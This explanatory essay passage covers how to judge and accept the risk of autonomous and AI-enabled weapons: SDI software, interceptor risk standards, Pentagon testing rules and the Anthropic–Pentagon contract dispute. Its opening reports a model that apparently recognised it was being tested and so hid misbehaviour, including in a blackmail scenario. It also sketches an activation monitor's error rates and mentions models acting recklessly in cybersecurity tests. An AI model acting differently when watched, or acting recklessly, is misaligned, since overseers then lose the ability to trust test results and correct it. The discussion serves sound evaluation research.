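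Partial methods can still reveal that a system did the right thing for the wrong reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this was because the model had recognised that they were tests. Kutasov and colleagues give another possible reason, that Anthropic had trained the model on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test. They found that in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Both explanations could be true, and either would make the perfect score poor evidence of how the model behaves outside the tests.

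The Jacobian lens is one method for reading out concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that filters out some misleading readings and more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary. A reading like "this is a test" could alert researchers to a thought the model never wrote down. They would then need to check whether it affected the model's actions, for example by suppressing it and running the test again.

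Such methods can also monitor a system in use. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that a monitor of internal activations flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to examine about 1,100 actions instead of 100,000, and if they stopped every harmful action the monitor flagged, ten harmful actions would still get through.

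That would be a large improvement, but it would reduce harmful actions only to one in 10,000. Researchers would also need known examples of harmful behaviour to measure the 90%, and the monitor might do worse on kinds of behaviour that nobody had seen before.

Interpretability is better at finding faults than at showing that a system has none. If an analysis indicates that an armed vehicle identifies combatants mainly by the buildings around them, testers know which scenes to try next. If the analysis finds no such problem, the vehicle may be sound, or the method may have missed a fault.

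## Deciding whether to rely on a system that is not fully assured

However much testers learn about how a system decides, some doubt remains, and someone has to choose whether to use it anyway. People can look for reasons to trust the system beyond test results and rely on it as far as those reasons justify, or they can do without it. The best-known argument for doing without such a system concerned a missile defence that the United States never built.

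### Parnas and missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), would have needed software to track thousands of warheads, tell them from decoys and aim weapons at them within minutes. The SDI office hired nine scientists at $1,000 a day to advise on the computing. Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that one of them, the software engineer David Parnas, soon resigned.

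Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, gave the reasons in essays submitted with the resignation. He said that they did not depend on political judgements. His main premises were about the task itself:

1. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack.
2. The attack would destroy or jam some of the sensors, weapons and communication links, and nobody could predict which.
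3. Nobody could test the system realistically before its first use.
4. The war would last 30 to 90 minutes, so people could hardly intervene and could not correct the program.
5. Every calculation would have a deadline, but nobody could work out beforehand how much computing the worst case would need.
6. The system would combine many weapons and sensors, each with complex software of its own, and these would keep changing.

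Parnas argued from experience, rather than from a calculated failure rate, that large programs become reliable only through use and correction. Programmers had flown out to Navy ships by helicopter to repair software, and in Vietnam they had left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. SDI's programmers would have no chance to correct their software this way. Parnas did not expect mathematical proof to replace use and correction, because people had proved only small programs correct and nobody could write a dependable specification for SDI's software.

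*Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986) argues that Reagan's goal of ending the fear of nuclear weapons required a defence that Americans could trust enough to give up deterrence. If they could not trust it, they would keep their own missiles and the programme would fail in its purpose, even if the software happened to work.

Some of the replies were weak. McCarthy (1985), a pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote in a letter that the critics seemed to be speaking beyond their competence in order to help the campaign against SDI. That remark concerns their motives and does not refute any of the six premises. The *Statement on SDI* (1985) also rejected the claim that reliable software was impossible, while admitting that the space programme had suffered system failures. Spacecraft software has often worked on its first real mission, but no enemy was trying to defeat it.

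The panel that Parnas had left gave a much better answer in December 1985. It agreed that a tightly coordinated defence would be too hard to program, and proposed loosely connected groups of battle stations that could fight on alone. This design addresses the second and sixth premises directly. It also weakens the third, because testers might learn about the whole system from trials of a small part. Charles Seitz, a panel member, defended SDI in a public debate with Parnas that year. Bowyer (2002) turned the debate into teaching material on safety-critical software. Parnas replied that the stations would still need each other's data to track warheads and recognise decoys, and that the software for one station would not be much simpler than the software for all of them.

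Other supporters said that the defence did not have to be perfect, because an attacker who could not tell how many warheads would get through might decide not to attack. This seems right, but it changes the system's purpose. An unreliable defence may be worth adding to deterrence, but using it to replace deterrence could be catastrophic. Parnas also feared that the Soviet Union would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence, because it could not assume that the defence would fail.

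His view of proof is outdated now that AI can write machine-checked proofs about whole operating systems. The first three premises hold up much better, since a proof about SDI would still have depended on guesses about the enemy. Later American missile defences have been far smaller, and their testers can at least try to intercept one real missile at a time.

### Three standards for acceptable risk

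The dispute over SDI was partly about what the defence had to be good enough for. Decision-makers can require a system to fail less often than a fixed rate, to do at least as well as the people it replaces, or to cause less loss than the available alternatives. The same machine, such as a weapon that defends a ship against missiles, can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Many warships already carry the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. The next year the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the same waters, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's own system correctly showed it climbing.

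In the invented example below, an enemy fires ten missiles at a ship during one deployment, and 1,000 harmless aircraft pass within range. Each missile that hits kills 20 sailors on average, and each mistaken shot kills 100 people.

| | Crew authorise every shot | Interceptor fires by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missiles that hit the ship | 20% | 5% |
| Mistaken shots | 1 per 100,000 aircraft | 1 per 20,000 aircraft |
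| Expected deaths on the ship | 40 | 10 |
| Expected deaths in aircraft | 1 | 5 |
| Expected deaths in total | 41 | 15 |

An absolute standard might allow one mistaken shot per million aircraft. The interceptor's rate is 50 times that limit, so under this standard it should stay switched off. But the crew's rate is ten times the limit, and if they may not fire either, the ship has no defence. By the 3/r bound, showing by testing that the interceptor met the standard would also require it to judge three million harmless aircraft without a mistake, which is the traffic of 3,000 deployments.

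Requiring the interceptor to do as well as the crew gives no clear answer. It stops more missiles but makes five times as many mistaken shots, so it passes if the test is total deaths and fails if it must match the crew on each kind of error. The result also depends on which crew is chosen, because an exhausted crew at the end of a deployment is easier to match than a fresh one. The choice of human baseline already makes a large difference to the figures for driverless cars.

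By the standard of least loss, the interceptor is much better, with 15 expected deaths against 41, but this depends on the number of missiles. On average, the interceptor saves three lives for each missile fired at the ship, while its mistaken shots cause four extra deaths per deployment whether or not anyone attacks. It is therefore the better choice if the captain expects two or more missiles, but the worse one on a quiet patrol. Switching to automatic mode only when an attack is likely would keep most of the benefit.

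The comparison also needs far less evidence. If ten missiles are expected, the interceptor would cause fewer deaths than the crew even if it fired on one in every 3,300 harmless aircraft. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is lower than that, testers would need to see it judge about 10,000 harmless aircraft without a mistake. The ship could gather that many cases in ten deployments by recording what the interceptor would have done. Fourteen test interceptions without a miss would show, with the same confidence, that it stops more than 80% of missiles of the kind tested. However, peacetime recordings may not predict how the interceptor would perform in war, when an enemy might fly close to an airliner on purpose.

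Least loss can make almost any system look acceptable if the alternative is bad enough, and people who want to use a system may leave out better alternatives. If the navy could divert nine in ten of the passing aircraft, the interceptor's expected total would fall from 15 deaths to 10.5. The ship might also do its job from further away. The total also doesn't show who dies. In the example, automatic fire saves 30 sailors but kills four more people in passing aircraft.

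### What the Pentagon's rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09*, first issued in 2012, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive's latest update to January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

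US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it leaves open what is appropriate. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither bans these weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", contrary to what many people think. The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to help programmes through the review process, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

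Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that it will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, that its design makes unintended attacks less likely or less harmful, and that testing is realistic and accounts for what an enemy might do. The required reliability depends on the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and the directive gives no number. Omitting a number is sensible for a rule that covers everything from small drones to ships, but it means the officials both choose the standard and judge whether the weapon meets it.

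The ship's interceptor would probably be exempt from this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against missiles and other objects in attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These weapons' narrow task and long history are reasonable grounds for an exemption, but Patriot crews were supervising an automatic mode in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft.

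The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review's requirements, except for the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the secretary to give notice of such waivers. This would not prevent waivers, but it would make it easier to notice if urgent waivers were becoming routine.

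On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to have been published by early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the new version cover software that chooses targets and assigns drones to attack them, as well as the drones themselves. Otherwise that software might escape review because it is not a physical weapon.

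The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets separate rules for operational testing of AI, in which military users try out a finished system under realistic conditions. Its requirements include a set of test data that the developers never receive, with some examples unlike those used in training. For example, a classifier trained only on house cats and tigers would also be tested on cougars.

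But the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is a common way to train agents for air combat, and generative AI includes language models such as Claude and ChatGPT. According to the manual, an update will follow once test procedures for these have matured. The exclusion does not ban them from weapons, and the directive still requires realistic testing. Testers of the systems that are hardest to test must therefore meet that requirement without an agreed procedure.

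### Fewer testers and more speed

In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which had issued the manual, to shrink from 94 staff to about 45, according to CreateLiveAI's *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* (2025). The aim was to cut bureaucracy and overhead. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025), two former directors of the office defended its role and wrote that faster innovation leaves commanders asking what will work in battle. The question is fair, though both have an obvious attachment to the office.

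The Pentagon was short of this expertise before the cuts took effect. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was its first AI chief, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that it "is not well postured yet" to test AI. By February 2026, another office, which oversees the responsible use of AI, had filled only three of its ten posts, according to a government audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

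Meanwhile, the department's ambitions grew. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI. In October, Hegseth issued a directive to speed up defences against drones. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the task force in charge said it would not accept slow bureaucracy when the threat moved fast.

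The case for speed is serious. Delay also causes deaths, as it did on the Stark, where the automatic weapon was available but not in use. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a rule that keeps a person in control may mean losing the drone. *Defining Autonomy* adds that forces learn from using these systems and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". The paper's evidence that Russia is ahead is harder to assess, because the paper describes Russia as fielding fully autonomous systems but also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy.

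The fullest recent analysis is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* by Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer. Steckler thinks a major war would remove many of the obstacles to military AI, but perhaps too late, because factories, training and doctrine take years to change. For example, the Army recently took twelve years to replace a fitness test. One technical obstacle is that the best object-detection models that fit on a drone perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

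But speed does not always bring the expected benefit. Steckler cites an official who said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. At that rate, one person checking targets around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, but in Steckler's view this did not lead to strategic success.

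Steckler would therefore modernise testing rather than make deep cuts to it, with better test environments and clear minimum requirements. He argues partly that soldiers will use AI widely only if they trust it, which should appeal to supporters of speed. The argument for speed also depends on comparing the harm a system may do with the harm of not having it, and testers provide the evidence about the first harm. A military that dismisses its testers may still be right to field a weapon quickly, but it will be less able to judge whether it is.

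### The dispute over Claude

The most public disagreement about these decisions began with Anthropic's contract with the US military, which allowed most uses of Claude but excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had until 27 February to accept.

Anthropic had refused the day before. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who runs the company, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but said that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but that the department had not accepted.

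The department's objection was mainly about authority. Hegseth wrote that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). A Pentagon spokesman had said that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the law and the military's own rules already set the limits, and a supplier should not add more. A commander who depends on software also needs to know that its maker will not withdraw or restrict it during an operation. The June presidential memorandum turned this into policy by telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system they depend on without the government's approval.

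Both sides could be right, because a use can be lawful and still be beyond what the software can reliably do. A supplier usually knows more than its customer about the product's weaknesses, and engineers would think it odd for an engine maker to sell an engine for a use it considered unsafe. But Amodei gave no failure rates in his statement, and a private company's judgement is a poor substitute for a public standard. The Pentagon's own test manual offers some support for the company's caution. According to the manual, in 2024 the department had no mature procedure for determining whether generative AI is reliable.

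The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* called this unprecedented for an American company. In March the department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion.

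The government had used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic afterwards, which cast doubt on whether it really feared sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk (Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

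The legal fight was about the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither result establishes whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon. Anthropic later found that its models had acted recklessly in cybersecurity tests, which is more relevant to reliability, though those tests did not involve weapons.

### Who may accept the risk

Someone must formally accept the risk that remains after testing. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general safety standard, greater risks require approval from more senior officials. A programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, but only a service's top acquisition official can accept a high one. For serious and high risks, a representative of the future users must also agree. According to the standard, nobody can estimate a software failure rate from past data as one can for a mechanical part. It therefore calls for more thorough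 analysis and testing the more control the software has, with the strictest requirements for software that can cause harm before anyone can intervene.

The users' agreement matters because the people who approve a weapon are rarely the ones it endangers. A programme manager who is late and over budget has reasons to accept a risk that a sailor would refuse. An assurance case can help the users' representative find the weak points.

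The presidential memorandum says that commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible and accountable for the lawful use of AI. That duty should not pass to a machine, but a captain who switches on the interceptor did not write its software, choose its training data or decide how much testing was enough. If the interceptor shoots down an airliner in conditions that its testers never tried, and nobody told the captain about that gap, the officials who approved the weapon should bear more responsibility than the captain. If the captain knew about the gap and used the weapon on a quiet patrol anyway, most of the blame shifts back to the captain.

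People can accept risks for themselves more easily than for others. A space agency that flies unproven software on a probe mostly risks its own money and its scientists' work, so its managers are well placed to decide. Sailors on a ship armed with an autonomous interceptor cannot refuse the weapon, but they chose a dangerous profession and the interceptor protects them. Passengers on a passing airliner get no benefit from it and have no say. The law of war gives them some protection by requiring commanders to take precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians, but it does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

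This is a good reason not to rely on the standard of least loss alone. A navy could use that standard to choose between the interceptor and the crew, and also set an absolute limit on the danger to outsiders. It could meet the limit partly by diverting flights or restricting automatic fire. The limit would have to be strict to give the passengers much protection, and the stricter it is, the harder it is to show by testing that the weapon meets it.
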